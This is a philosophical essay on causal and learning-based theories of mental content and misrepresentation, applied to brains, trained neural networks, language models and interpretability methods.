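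Hilary Putnam raised a related problem in his Gifford lecture *A Theory of Reference*. People who pretend to be soldiers cause others to use the word "soldier". If they didn't, it would probably be because the word had come to mean something else, in which case real soldiers wouldn't cause its use either, so the dependence would run both ways. Fodor could instead imagine people who are never fooled by impostors, but Putnam thought such people too unlike actual humans to be the relevant comparison. He also suspected that the theory was circular. When asked what would happen if cats no longer caused people to say "cat", we naturally imagine that the word has changed its meaning, but the theory is supposed to explain meaning.

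The same suspicion arises for brain states. A brain state is a chemical event, and it is puzzling that foxes can cause it only because dogs can. We could explain this by saying that the state means "dog" and the perceiver mistakes foxes for dogs, but that again assumes the meaning. The case of lookalikes can be explained without mentioning meaning, since foxes and dogs affect the cells through the same visual features. Such an explanation is much harder to find for the question about Shelties, which seems to cause the state through what its words mean.

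Fodor answered a related charge of circularity, which arises because a physicist's thoughts respond to protons only through her many beliefs about laboratory equipment. He replied that the theory needs only the fact that protons reliably control the thought, and can leave out the beliefs through which they do so. This reply would also answer Boghossian's worry about background beliefs. Cummins compared it to identifying caloric, the heat-fluid of early physics, as whatever increases in a pan of water on a lighted stove. That description picks something out without explaining what it is.

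Explaining the dependence by a shared look creates another difficulty, because dogs trigger the cells through that look just as foxes do. Suppose, unrealistically, that dogs affect the cells only through one pattern on the retina. If the pattern stopped triggering the cells, dogs would stop triggering them too. But if dogs changed their appearance, the pattern would still trigger the cells whenever it occurred. The connection with dogs therefore depends on the connection with the pattern, but not the reverse, so by Fodor's conditions the state means the pattern. Real animals recognise dogs by many sights, sounds and smells. No single pattern is then fundamental, because dogs could trigger the cells without it. But dogs aren't fundamental either, because each pattern would still trigger the cells if dogs changed. With no fundamental connection, the state has no content under the theory. Fodor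 discussed this problem in 1990, and philosophers still disagree about how a causal theory can make the state mean dogs rather than the sensory patterns they produce.

Direct stimulation of the brain bypasses the senses, so an electrode could make the dog cells fire even if dogs had no effect on them. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa pointed out in 1994 that this violates the second condition, and that it would do so for almost every brain state. Artificial networks raise the same difficulty, because an engineer can overwrite a unit's output with any number.

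The theory also has trouble with kinds that people cannot tell apart. Jadeite and nephrite are different minerals, but people once could not distinguish them and called both "jade". If jadeite had then lost its power to make people think "jade", nephrite would have lost it too, and vice versa. Neither connection is more basic, so on this theory the thought can't mean either mineral. It can't mean jade in general either, since breaking the connection with one mineral would break the connection with jade. The thought would then mean nothing, which is hard to believe when people used it to buy and carve stones. A learning history can sometimes settle the meaning when present dispositions can't. Monarchs and viceroys may now affect Dretske's bird in exactly the same way, but what it ate while learning is still a reason to take its state to mean "monarch".

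### Where correction is heading

Fodor wrote in his 1990 book that frogs will snap at small pellets as if they were flies and are prepared to do so forever, while people who swat at things that aren't flies can discover their mistake and recover. Buckner built a theory of content on this ability to recover. Suppose a state now responds to a cluster of features in the animal's environment. Its forward-looking content is the property that error-correcting learning, when it works properly, would very probably make the state better at indicating in that environment, "if it is revised at all".

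Buckner mentions someone applying an apple concept to wax fruit, and he works through a similar case involving a decoy duck. The same steps apply to the apple. A woman sees something red, round and shiny in a bowl and goes into her apple state. Past experience has connected that state with a sweet smell, a certain weight and crisp flesh, so she expects these too. When she picks the thing up and bites it, it is light and tastes of wax. This prediction error leads her brain to rely less on shininess and more on smell and weight. Over many such corrections, the state would respond more reliably to apples, because apples have all these features together in her environment. Its content was therefore "apple" when she reached for the bowl, and the tokening was false.

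Her brain compares the taste it expected with the taste it got, which requires no information about where the state will end up. So this isn't backwards causation, though it may look as if a future content decides what counts as an error today. Not every revision counts as correct, either. If she concluded that apples never sit in bowls, she would soon meet some that did, and the new errors would tend to reverse the change.

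Buckner's main model of such learning is a network that Mark Gluck and Catherine Myers proposed for the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. The network predicts its next input and adjusts its weights according to the difference between the prediction and what arrives. Its middle layer has fewer units than its input layer, so it can't memorise every pattern and has to merge patterns that lead to the same results while keeping apart those that lead to different ones. Buckner thinks this pushes the network's states towards clusters of features that reliably occur together, and that for simple animals these clusters mostly correspond to natural kinds.

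He excludes networks that learn from an outside signal giving the right answer, because the programmer who supplies the signal would then be fixing the content that the theory should explain. This rules out labels such as "dog" as a source of forward-looking content. It less clearly rules out language models in their first stage of training, when the text itself shows whether a prediction was right.

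A state can have forward-looking content long before learning finishes, if it ever does. Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw a tiger and called it a "big kitty". She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so her past responses don't favour "cat" over "cat or tiger". Buckner argues that her state already meant "cat", because children who make this mistake reliably learn to correct it. He accepts that in some children learning might instead revise the state towards "tiger", or the state might be so evenly balanced between the two meanings that learning would split it in two. The theory depends on which revision is by far the most likely, and in an evenly balanced case there may not be one.

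Buckner's evidence comes from ravens, which hide food and steal one another's stores. In a 2016 experiment, Thomas Bugnyar, Stephan Reber and Buckner taught ravens to spy through a peephole on food that an experimenter was hiding. The ravens later hid food next to a covered window while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. They behaved as they did when another bird was watching in full view, but only when the peephole was open. No bird was in sight, so they can't have been responding to the direction of another's gaze. Buckner concludes that their state meant "seeing" even before it had any connection with peepholes. The experiment is good evidence that ravens can extend what they know about being watched to a new cue. It doesn't settle what the state meant beforehand, because its content might have widened when the ravens learned about the peephole.

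A state can be false even if it is never corrected, because its content depends on how learning would probably revise it. If the woman leaves the wax fruit in the bowl and never thinks of it again, her state was still false. But if the frog can't change its response however many pellets it swallows, it has no forward-looking content, so it isn't wrong about flies when it snaps at a pellet. It may have simpler content, such as "small, dark, moving speck". When a reviewer asked about creatures that can't improve, Buckner maintained that we shouldn't credit them with contents finer than their best discriminations.

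Dretske's bird is a case between the woman and the frog. It could learn that viceroys are edible by eating some, but the state in question makes it avoid them, so while it does, it never gets the evidence that would correct it. If content depends on what the bird would learn from eating viceroys, then avoiding one is a mistake. If content depends on which revisions are likely in the bird's actual life, there may be none that would separate viceroys from monarchs. Buckner's definition refers to likely revisions in the actual environment, but he also describes repeated exposure to impostors and a chance to learn from the consequences. The two tests can give different results for any error that prevents its own discovery.

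### States without a learning history

Fodor objected in 1984 that if misrepresentation depends on learning, only learned states can misrepresent. Suppose a chick hatches with a state that makes it crouch under hawk shapes, and on its first day it crouches under a toy kite. The chick seems to be wrong, but it has learned nothing, so Dretske's 1981 account gives its state no content that could be false. Fodor thought that a good deal of information is innate and that some of it could be false.

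A defender of learning can reply that natural selection gives the chick's state its function, much as learning gives functions to acquired states. This is plausible, but it gives up the claim that learning alone explains error, and it brings back the problem of specifying the function exactly, which arose for the bacterium. On Buckner's theory, the state can mean "hawk" if the chick would learn to ignore kites while still crouching under hawks, because the theory doesn't depend on how a state began.

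Swampman is a harder case, since he lacks an evolutionary history as well. In Donald Davidson's 1987 thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical duplicate of a living person. The duplicate talks and swats flies as the original would. According to Lalor's *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* (1998), Fodor thinks that the right lawful relations to the environment are enough for content, whatever a creature's past. Swampman has these relations from his first moment, so he could also be wrong from the start. On theories that derive content from evolution or learning, he has no thoughts when he appears. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander went further and denied that he could begin to learn, because learning builds on perceptual abilities that evolution has to supply.

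Lalor explains why anyone would accept this by imagining that he has a heart attack just as his duplicate appears with the same blocked artery. Lalor's heart has malfunctioned because natural selection favoured hearts for pumping blood, but the duplicate's hasn't, because there is nothing it is supposed to do. If being supposed to do something requires a history, then so does being mistaken. Defenders of such theories add that they are investigating the nature of content in the actual world, and that intuitions about a wildly improbable accident shouldn't count for much. This seems a fair reply to the intuition alone, but the theories still imply that two creatures could be identical in every physical respect although only one of them could ever be mistaken.

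Lalor thinks Swampman lacks content only briefly. When a fly buzzes past, he follows it with his eyes and waves a hand at it. These movements succeed, and the feedback leads his brain to keep the structures that produced them. From then on those structures have a history, and his state is about the fly. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026), a paper on what machine-learning researchers mean by "representation", attributes a similar view to Nicholas Shea. On Shea's view, a new duplicate has no settled content but acquires it by interacting with its surroundings and learning from feedback. Neither view allows Swampman's first thought to be a mistake. If the first animal he sees is a fox at dusk and he thinks "dog", there has not yet been any feedback to make the thought false.

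### Networks that are copied, built by hand or frozen

A copied network resembles Swampman only superficially. The copy has had no training of its own, but it has its weights because training gave them to the original, whereas Swampman has no such link to the person he resembles. If training connected a unit to the output "dog" because the unit responded to dogs, the same fact explains the connection in the copy. A historical theory can therefore let the copy inherit the original's content.

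A programmer can also set weights by hand, for example by giving two neighbouring pixels the weights −1 and 1 to detect vertical edges. If their brightnesses are 20 and 200, the unit's output is 180, and if both are 200, it is 0. The unit has learned nothing, so on a pure learning account it has at most the kind of meaning a doorbell has, which comes from its maker's intentions. Shea allows functions to come from design as well as from learning. For Fodor, it doesn't matter who or what set the weights, as long as the unit now has the right lawful connections with edges.

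A network whose weights came from luck would be a true counterpart of Swampman. A network with only 100 weights, each stored in 16 bits, has 2<sup>1,600</sup> possible settings, or about 10<sup>482</sup>, so nobody will match a particular trained network by drawing weights at random. But one unit could easily happen to respond to dogs before training starts. If training then strengthens the unit's influence on the output because it responds to dogs, Dretske's 1988 account applies from then on. On Lalor's view, feedback that merely preserves the unit might be enough to give it content. On Fodor's view, the unit could have content before training begins.

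The theories disagree most sharply over a network whose weights no longer change. Suppose engineers froze the weights of the network that trained on dogs and cats in the park, then installed it on the farm. This case is convenient for Dretske because learning stopped at a definite moment. If the unit acquired the content "dog" in training, it keeps that content, so firing at the fox is a misrepresentation. Freezing makes no difference to Fodor's theory as such, because the network still responds to dogs and foxes in lawful ways. But a frozen network can't learn to notice bushy tails, so the foxes would have to lose their effect in some other way. Engineers could alter the fox photographs, alter the dog photographs, or change the weights so that both responses disappear, but they would still need to know which of these changes the theory is about.

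On Buckner's theory, the frozen network seems to be like the frog. It will respond to foxes in the same way however often it is wrong, so it has no forward-looking content and its unit isn't mistaken about dogs. Engineers could restart training to improve the network, but the direction of revision would then depend on the examples they chose. A frozen language model is less like the frog, because it may give better answers for the rest of a conversation after a user corrects it. Its weights stay the same, though, and Buckner's definition concerns lasting changes to the state itself. It's unclear whether a correction that disappears with the conversation should count.

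Suppose a second network has the same weights but keeps learning by predicting its next camera image. Suppose also that its dog state is on course to respond only to dogs. A fox walks past both cameras and produces the same activity in both networks. On Buckner's view, only the network that is still learning has misrepresented the fox, whereas on Dretske's view both have, if their shared training gave the state the content "dog".

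## The view that training fixes what a neural network represents

On Dretske's view, a network can mistake a fox for a dog only if learning gave one of its states the content "dog". Several philosophers now argue that ordinary training can give a network's states content. Most of them treat training as a form of selection that keeps some internal states because of what those states tracked, much as natural selection kept hearts because they pumped blood. They disagree about how much of a state's content selection explains by itself, and how much depends on the training examples or on the people who wrote and labelled them.

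### How training could give a unit a function

In the network that trained on photographs from the park, a unit might have an input that is high when a picture contains a long muzzle. Given a photograph of a dog, the training program calculates that raising the unit's total by 0.01 would lower the loss by 0.005, a slope of 0.5. If the muzzle input is 2 and the program moves each weight by a tenth of that weight's slope, the muzzle weight rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 2, or 0.1. A photograph of a cat may lower the weights on the inputs that cats produce. After thousands of such steps, the unit responds mainly to dogs because responding to dogs helped the network label them correctly.

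Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training is enough like natural selection to satisfy theories that derive content from functions. Weight settings that reduce prediction error tend to survive training, as traits that raise fitness tend to survive in a species. They concede that mutations arise at random, whereas training moves weights towards lower loss, but they don't think this matters, because both processes set a standard for how well a part does its job. If anything, the difference helps their case, because natural selection acts on whole animals, which either leave offspring or don't, while the training program calculates a separate slope for every weight. Engineers who kept a complete log could look up which photographs strengthened the muzzle weight, whereas biologists have no such record for the heart.

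Not everything that survives training has a function. Hearts make a thumping noise, but the noise doesn't explain why animals have hearts. Similarly, a unit might respond to stripes because of its random starting weights and have no effect on the output. Its slope would be zero on every example, so training would not change it, and its response to stripes would have no function.

Much of this literature draws on Nicholas Shea's 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science*, which starts from what a system achieves. Suppose a farm's gate controller learns from feedback to open the gate for the farm's dogs. At first it opens the gate at random. After 500 openings, an internal state controls the motor, because opening the gate when that state occurred usually let a dog in. On Shea's view, letting dogs in is now one of the controller's functions, because learning has stabilised this behaviour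 as a result of what it achieved. The state represents whatever condition it correlates with that explains how the controller lets dogs in.

Suppose foxes also set off the state 12 times during learning, and the gate opened for them. "Dog or fox" would cover more of the state's occurrences than "dog", but it would explain no more of the controller's successes, because letting in a fox wasn't a success. The state therefore means "dog" and was already false on those 12 occasions. This is close to Rupert's reading of recruitment.

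### What predicting text could select for

Language models are a harder case, because the loss compares their predictions only with more text. It seems that training could select states for predicting words but not for tracking what the words are about. In the 2023 version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière respond by distinguishing two kinds of function. A model's proximate function is to predict the next piece of text. Its ultimate functions are whatever else training selects it to achieve by doing so, and some of these could involve the world.

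Their less controversial argument concerns the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, and a program then adjusts the weights to make the preferred answers more probable. If people choose the more accurate answer, the program strengthens certain internal states because they carry information about the facts. The standard of success for those states then depends on the facts. The model doesn't have to be very accurate, as long as training kept the states for this reason.

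The difficulty is that the program has access only to people's choices. Suppose people compare 1,000 pairs, and a common misconception leads them to prefer the false answer in 40. A state that tracked the truth would predict 960 of their choices, while a state that tracked their opinions would predict all 1,000, so the loss would be lower for the state that tracked opinions. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that tracking the facts was useful because people were usually right. That seems reasonable, but it means that the state's connection to the facts depends on people's opinions as well as on the loss.

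They also respond to a 2024 objection from Jumbly Grindrod, who finds it odd that a relatively marginal procedure could make the difference between having meaning and lacking it, when models are already impressive before the procedure begins. They reply that meaning and impressiveness are separate, since quite simple animals have meaningful internal states. The reply is fair, but it commits them to an odd result. They imagine a model that goes through only the first stage of training but by luck ends up with the same weights as one that completed both. States that got their content from people's preferences in the normal model would have no such content in the lucky one, even though the two models would always give identical answers.

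Grindrod's objection would matter less if the first stage could supply content too. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, more controversially, that it sometimes can. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model that tracks the situation can predict many texts without storing each of them. The loss should therefore favour states that track what the texts describe, at least where this is the most efficient way to predict them. Goldstein and Levinstein make the same point about physics textbooks, whose next word is easier to predict with some grasp of physics.

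The best evidence comes from Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on 64 squares. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained probes, which are separate small classifiers, to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's internal activity. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. The probes might have computed the board from a stored list of moves, so the researchers also altered the activity that seemed to represent a square. The model's predictions changed to match the altered board, which is good evidence that it was using this information.

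Othello suits the argument unusually well because its rules settle exactly which moves are legal. Conversation has no such rules, and Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the first stage of training probably produces world-involving functions only in limited domains. Even in Othello, the list of moves determines the position on the board, so a state that tracks the board also tracks a complicated property of the text. The experiment shows that the model does more than memorise sequences, but it can't show whether the state is about the board or the list of moves.

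Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that a model trained only to match photographs with captions acquires world-involving functions, because nothing rewards it for tracking more than the matching requires. This seems too strict by the standard they apply to Othello, where training a model to predict moves could select a state for tracking the board. Similarly, if tracking dogs is an efficient way to match photographs with captions, training could select a state for tracking dogs.

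### Examples, loss or speakers

"Training fixes content" can mean three different things. Suppose annotators label photographs for a dog detector. By "dog" they mean domestic dogs, but mistake some zoo wolves for huskies and label them "dog" too. After training, one unit fires at 1,000 of the photographs: 900 of dogs, 30 of wolves and 70 of long-haired cats. Firing at the dogs and wolves lowers the loss, while firing at the cats raises it slightly, although other units usually stop the network from classifying them as dogs.

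If the training distribution fixes content, everything that activates the unit in training counts, so the unit means "dog, wolf or long-haired cat" and has never been wrong. If selection by the loss fixes content, the unit means "dog or wolf" and was wrong 70 times, because under the training labels the network was rewarded for treating wolves as dogs, while responding to cats was never useful. If the annotators' meaning fixes content, the unit means "dog" and was wrong 100 times.

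The view that the training distribution alone fixes meaning is the crude causal theory restricted to the training period, so every misfire in training becomes part of the meaning. The distribution also can't explain why two networks might learn different things from the same labelled examples, which can happen when their designers choose different loss functions.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, give human speakers a larger role. They start from Kripke's account of names, on which somebody first attaches a name to a thing, perhaps by pointing at it, and later speakers inherit the name by intending to use it as others do. SmartCredit, their imaginary program for rating loan applicants, has never pointed at anything and has no such intentions, but its programmers trained it on past cases that people had coded "high risk" or "low risk". Cappelen and Dever suggest that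 this training anchors the program's outputs to the property of being high risk, much as pointing attaches a name to a thing.

They leave open how training fixes what the outputs mean. Suppose a programmer called Pat codes thousands of old cases to train SmartCredit, and marks as high risk three people who in fact repaid their loans. The system's "high risk" output might mean the property that the cases marked high risk really share, which is "high risk, or one of those three people", or it might mean what Pat intended, which is just "high risk". If Pat also makes up some applicants, there is no fact about whether those invented people would have repaid a loan, so perhaps SmartCredit has learned to detect people who Pat thinks wouldn't repay.

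The formula for the loss raises a similar question. Suppose SmartCredit gives a probability of 0.01 that an applicant is high risk, and the applicant is. One common formula, the Brier score, adds up squared errors and gives a penalty of 1.96. If the probability were 0.001, the penalty would be only 2.00. A logarithmic formula gives 2 and 3 (using logarithms to base 10), so it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. If SmartCredit makes confident mistakes about bitcoin speculators in particular, the choice of formula could affect whether its outputs are best read as "high risk" or as "a bitcoin speculator, or some other high-risk person". Cappelen and Dever would choose the theory of content that gives the program's users the most knowledge, and that choice might depend on whether the bank lends to bitcoin speculators at all.

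This doesn't meet Boghossian's demand for an account that doesn't presuppose meaning, since Pat's intentions and the bank's interests both presuppose it. Cappelen and Dever can accept this, because they assume that people have contentful thoughts and ask only how programs could share in them. Their approach is plausible for outputs that people read, such as a score on a loan officer's screen. It is much less plausible for a unit in the middle of a network, because the annotators who labelled dogs had no intentions about muzzles.

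One of Cappelen and Dever's cases shows how much the three claims can differ. Engineers train a network to recognise Pacific black ducks, then use a second program to adjust its weights according to a written description of another species, the eider. The new network usually identifies eiders correctly, though it has never trained on a photograph of one and no loss has ever rewarded it for finding one. If its outputs mean "eider", that must be because of what the engineers intended or what the description meant. Cappelen and Dever don't decide whether the outputs do mean "eider".

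Language models depend on speakers in a different way. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as another link in this chain of communication. On their account, human writers connect the model with uranium, but its states represent uranium only if training also selected them for tracking it. This combination seems better than either part alone, because the chain explains how a state could be related to uranium and selection explains how it could be wrong. The account would still imply that the dog detector is correct when it fires at a wolf. That is tolerable, because the engineers can call the firing a scored error and blame the labels.

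### A network that almost carries out a computation

We need to describe what a state does before we can say what training selected it for. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, look for such a description at the level of algorithms. On their account, a network carries out an algorithm if researchers can match parts or patterns of its activity with the algorithm's steps, so that interfering with a step has the same effects as interfering with the matching activity. Their main example is a puzzle that psychologists have used with infants and apes. The subject sees two shapes and two faces, and must judge whether the relation between the shapes, same or different, also holds between the faces. A simple algorithm for this compares the shapes, compares the faces, and then compares the two results.

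If a network follows this algorithm, one of its states serves as the result of comparing the faces. The state carries information about whether the expressions match, and later stages use that information. Suppose there are 20 possible expressions, and so 400 ordered pairs. The network goes into its "same" state for the 20 matching pairs, but also for a grimace followed by a grin, for which it then gives the wrong answer. It's natural to say that it has misrepresented the grimace and the grin as the same.

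However, the network can also be described by a rival algorithm, which is the same as the simple one except that its middle step checks whether the expressions match or are a grimace followed by a grin. The network follows this algorithm perfectly and the simple one only approximately. On a strict reading, the state therefore means "same, or a grimace then a grin", so it was true, and the disjunction problem returns. As Geiger and colleagues recognise, a network like this can misrepresent only if we have a reason to prefer the less accurate description.

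They suggest two reasons. The wider system may treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it, as on Buckner's theory. Or the simple algorithm may be better at predicting what happens next. If a child who solves the puzzle with faces then sees arrows pointing up and down, the simple algorithm predicts success, and the clause about grimaces doesn't help. But usefulness for prediction depends partly on what the explainers want to know, so misrepresentation would too. Selection could supply a reason that doesn't depend on the explainers' interests. If the grimace and grin appeared in training and raised the loss each time, then the state survived because it detected matching faces, despite its response to that pair.

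Without such a restriction, an account based on causal structure alone lets far too many algorithms count as the one a network carries out. In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, every network carries out every algorithm for the task it solves if researchers may match the two in any way, however complicated. Most researchers allow only simple matchings, such as rotating the space of a layer's activity. Geiger and colleagues keep the permissive definition of carrying out an algorithm, which leaves out the network's history, but add that explaining how a network will behave on new inputs, or after more training, requires knowing how it learns.

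Landau and Keren reach a similar conclusion about a popular way of comparing networks. Minyoung Huh and colleagues had found that as models grow, they increasingly agree about which inputs are similar, and suggested that the models are converging on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren object that such agreement can't determine what any state is about. If two networks both group foxes with dogs, they agree just as closely whether both are mistaken or both mean "dog or fox". The agreement may also be weaker than it looked. Landau and Keren cite a 2026 paper by Gröger and colleagues, who found that larger models offer more opportunities for chance correlations, and that many of the reported effects disappeared once they corrected for this.

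### A horse feature that fires at a cow

These questions matter in practice for interpretability, the study of what a network's parts do. Researchers often label a feature, which may be a single unit or a pattern across many units, by looking at which inputs activate it. Suppose a feature activates on 960 pictures of horses and 40 pictures of cows in the dark. Either the feature also represents cows in the dark, or it represents only horses and is wrong 40 times. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue between speakers called John and Steve, discusses a case like this.

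*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* argues that methods based on correlation can't distinguish a state that represents horses but is sometimes wrong from one that stands for a jumble of things. A researcher who searches for a state that is active exactly when a horse is present may pass over the network's real horse state because of its errors, or may find it and conclude that it stands for a jumble. The speakers suggest asking what training optimised the feature to do, although John isn't sure this is the right solution.

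What the feature means affects how researchers should expect later parts of the network to use it. If it means "horse or cow in the dark", later parts may combine it with signs of darkness and correctly classify the animal as a cow. If it means "horse" and has misfired, they will probably treat the animal as a horse. Researchers can test this by showing the network a cow in the dark and suppressing the feature. If the output changes from "horse" to "cow", the feature was causing the later parts to misclassify the animal. If the output was already "cow", and becomes less confident without the feature, the wider meaning fits the feature's use better.

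A commenter on the dialogue would drop the appeal to selection and look only at the predictions that the state leads to. Suppose someone is about to shine a torch on a cow at night. An observer who expects brown fur or black and white patches with equal probability may have a state that means "horse or cow at night". If the observer confidently expects a horse, the torch will show that the observer was wrong. This approach works well for a network that predicts its next input, and it doesn't depend on the network's history. But a failed prediction doesn't identify which state was at fault. The feature might have correctly reported "horse or cow in the dark", and a later stage might have wrongly concluded that it was a horse. The approach also can't be applied to a classifier that only outputs a label, because the classifier makes no further prediction to check.

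Another commenter doubts that past selection could make the firing a malfunction. If no cow appeared in the dark during training, nothing selected against responding to one. The response to this cow is a side effect of useful responses to other animals, but so is the response to any horse that wasn't in the training data. A defender can reply that the new horse, unlike the cow, shares the property that made the earlier responses useful. That reply assumes that the useful property was being a horse rather than having a horse-like outline. The firing is easier to call an error if cows in the dark appeared in training with the label "cow", because then the loss penalized those firings.

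An apparent error may come from the researcher's instruments. A common way to find features is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activity from a small number of active parts. The autoencoder has its own loss, so one of its parts may fire at dark cows because of how the autoencoder was trained, even though the original network's horse state is inactive. The original network may also detect the cow correctly a few layers later. Researchers have to rule out both possibilities before concluding that the original network made a mistake.

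A more radical objection in the comments is that training may not give each unit a simple content of its own, because it selects for how well the whole network performs. Suppose one unit fires at horses and submarines, and another at horses and tarantula legs. When both fire, the picture probably shows a horse, and the network can label it correctly. The first unit's response to a submarine is then part of a working code, so it would be wrong to call it an error.

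How often real units work like this is an empirical question. But even a unit whose main function is to detect horses could activate in response to a cow in the dark, and we would still have to decide whether that response was part of its function.

### Tracing a state back to its examples

If selection gives a state its content, it would help to know which training examples were responsible for the selection. Training-data attribution estimates how much each example contributed to a network's current behavior. The obvious method is to remove an example, train the network again and compare the results, but doing this for each of a million photographs would mean training a million more networks, so researchers use approximations.

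One approach tracks how each training example changed the weights. Suppose a unit's response is its muzzle weight times its muzzle input, plus its tail weight times its tail input. At one step of training, a photograph of a spaniel raises the muzzle weight by 0.1 and the tail weight by 0.02. For a photograph of a fox with a muzzle input of 2 and a tail input of 1, that step raises the unit's response by 0.1 × 2 + 0.02 × 1, or 0.22. Adding up these changes over every step that used the spaniel gives an estimate of how much it contributed to the unit's response to the fox. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted from statistics in 2017, instead estimate how the finished network's weights would differ if one example had counted for slightly more. Researchers usually apply these methods to a network's outputs, but the same mathematics works for the activity of an internal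 unit.

Attribution could show which training photographs gave the horse feature its response to dark cows. The response might come entirely from photographs of horses, in which case the cows trigger it only because they look similar. Or it might come partly from photographs of dark cows that an annotator had labelled "horse". In that case the loss rewarded the network for responding to dark cows, and anyone who thinks that selection fixes content has a reason to count the response as correct. You can't tell which happened from the finished weights alone, because two networks with identical weights could differ in this way.

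Current methods cannot yet settle such cases. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion weights. In the larger models, the passages that most influenced an answer were often related to it by theme, not just by wording. But the study estimated influence on the models' answers, not on the content of their internal states. In 2022 Juhan Bae and colleagues found that influence functions often match poorly with what happens when researchers remove an example and retrain a neural network. Even perfect estimates would identify only the influential examples, not the property that made them useful. For example, if the 500 most influential pictures all showed horses, they would also all show horse-like outlines.

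## Whether learning has an end

To trace a state's content back to its training examples, we need to know which part of training to look at. In 1981, Dretske proposed the learning period. But real learning rarely ends as clearly as the child's lessons about birds, and this was Fodor's first objection in 1984.

### Shaping a symbol and using it in earnest

Fodor argued that no principled line separates the learning period from what follows it. There is no moment when experience stops shaping someone's use of a symbol and she starts to use it "in earnest". A four-year-old who says "bird" at the window is usually both telling her father what she sees and giving him a chance to correct her.

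Fodor doubted that idealising the untidy end of the learning period could make it rigorous enough to support the distinction between truth and falsity. Suppose a child sees her first airplane on day 300 and says "bird", and nobody corrects her. If her learning period ended on day 299, she was wrong, and she will be wrong about every airplane she later calls a bird. If it ended on day 301, the airplane is one of the causes that fix the content, so the content is "bird or airplane" and she was right. A physicist who ignores friction when predicting how long a ball takes to roll down a track gets an answer that is only slightly wrong, but moving the end of the learning period by two days changes the verdict on every airplane the child calls a bird for the rest of her life.

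In his 1983 summary, Dretske suggested instead that learning ends when the learner succeeds. The lessons have given a child the concept of a bird once she can identify birds and tell them from other animals. But someone has to decide what counts as success. A child who says "bird" to both birds and bats has learned perfectly if the lesson was about flying animals with backbones. The test works only because the teacher already has birds in mind, so it assumes the content that the theory should explain.

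Dretske also allowed that learning might continue after the child passes the test. A child who has learned to recognise water may have a concept that only approximates the adult one, and this concept may be refined "as time goes by". Suppose she calls a glass of white vinegar "water". If her concept so far is "clear liquid", she is right, but if she says the same thing as an adult, she will be wrong. Her meaning must have changed at some point in between, and Dretske gave no rule for finding that point.

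Buckner claims that learning is lifelong and that people can keep improving the connection between their representations and the world for decades, citing a 1991 work on expertise by Ericsson and Smith. A radiologist, for example, may still be getting better at recognising tumours after thirty years. If her learning period has not ended, then on the 1981 account everything that has ever set off her tumour state is part of that state's content, so she has not yet made a mistake.

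But her improvement also suggests that her meaning has stayed the same. Suppose that she used to mistake 10 in every 100 harmless shadows for tumours, and now mistakes 2. This is an improvement only if her state meant "tumour" all along. If it used to mean "tumour, or a shadow that looks like one", she made no mistakes then and has merely started thinking about something narrower. Lifelong learning is therefore good evidence against a sharp end to learning, but not evidence that meaning changes whenever skill does.

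The objection does less damage to Dretske's 1988 account, at least as Rupert reads it. On that reading, mistakes can happen during learning, so the account doesn't need a date after which errors become possible. Its defenders still have to say whether later experience can change a content that earlier experience fixed. Fodor treated the problem of where learning ends as a preliminary to his main objection, which concerns what would have happened if the learner had encountered other things during learning.

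### A vague end, a weighted history or a recent one

A defender of Dretske could accept that the boundary is vague. Nobody can say exactly when dusk becomes night, but noon is clearly day. Similarly, it may be unclear whether the child's learning had ended on day 300, but if she calls an airplane a bird at the age of twenty, she is clearly mistaken. This answers the demand for a precise moment, but it also implies that some thoughts, such as the child's thought about the airplane, will be neither true nor false. That is strange because the airplane isn't a borderline case of anything, whereas a man can be a borderline case of baldness because of how much hair he has. The reply also requires clear cases of use after learning, and the radiologist may never provide one.

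Another option is to drop the idea that learning ends and count the whole history, weighting each cause by how much it contributed to the state's present role. Ryder's theory, on which only some causes help a nerve cell to settle, is similar. An airplane that made the child say "bird" would count for little if her father's correction weakened the response. The radiologist's false alarms would also count for little, so she could have been wrong from her first year. But contributions come in degrees, while a state means either "dog" or "dog or fox", so the theorist has to say how large a share of the history foxes need before they become part of the content. Any figure seems as arbitrary as a date for the end of learning.

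A third approach relies only on recent history. Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in 1994 that a biological trait's function is whatever explains why natural selection has maintained it recently. The ancestors of penguins used their wings to fly, but penguins have kept theirs because wings help them swim. By analogy, a state's content would depend on what has recently kept it in its role. This easily explains how meaning changes, perhaps too easily, because a mistake that persists for long enough becomes true. The theorist also has to say how far back "recent" goes. If nothing has reinforced a state for years, it has either lost its content or kept the last one it had, and the second option amounts to having a learning period that ended.

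In 1973 the philosopher Gareth Evans described a case that helps to test these replies. As he told it, "Madagascar" comes from a name for part of the African mainland, which Marco Polo applied to the island after misunderstanding sailors' reports. Polo made a mistake, because he meant to use the name as his informants did. But an atlas that labels the island "Madagascar" today is correct. Evans was objecting to Kripke's account of names, which implies that the name still refers to part of the mainland because Polo intended to follow his informants.

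If a single learning period had fixed the name's reference for good, every modern atlas would be wrong. A defender of the account could say that a second learning period began after Polo, but would then have to say when. Artiga raised the same problem for Prinz's theory.

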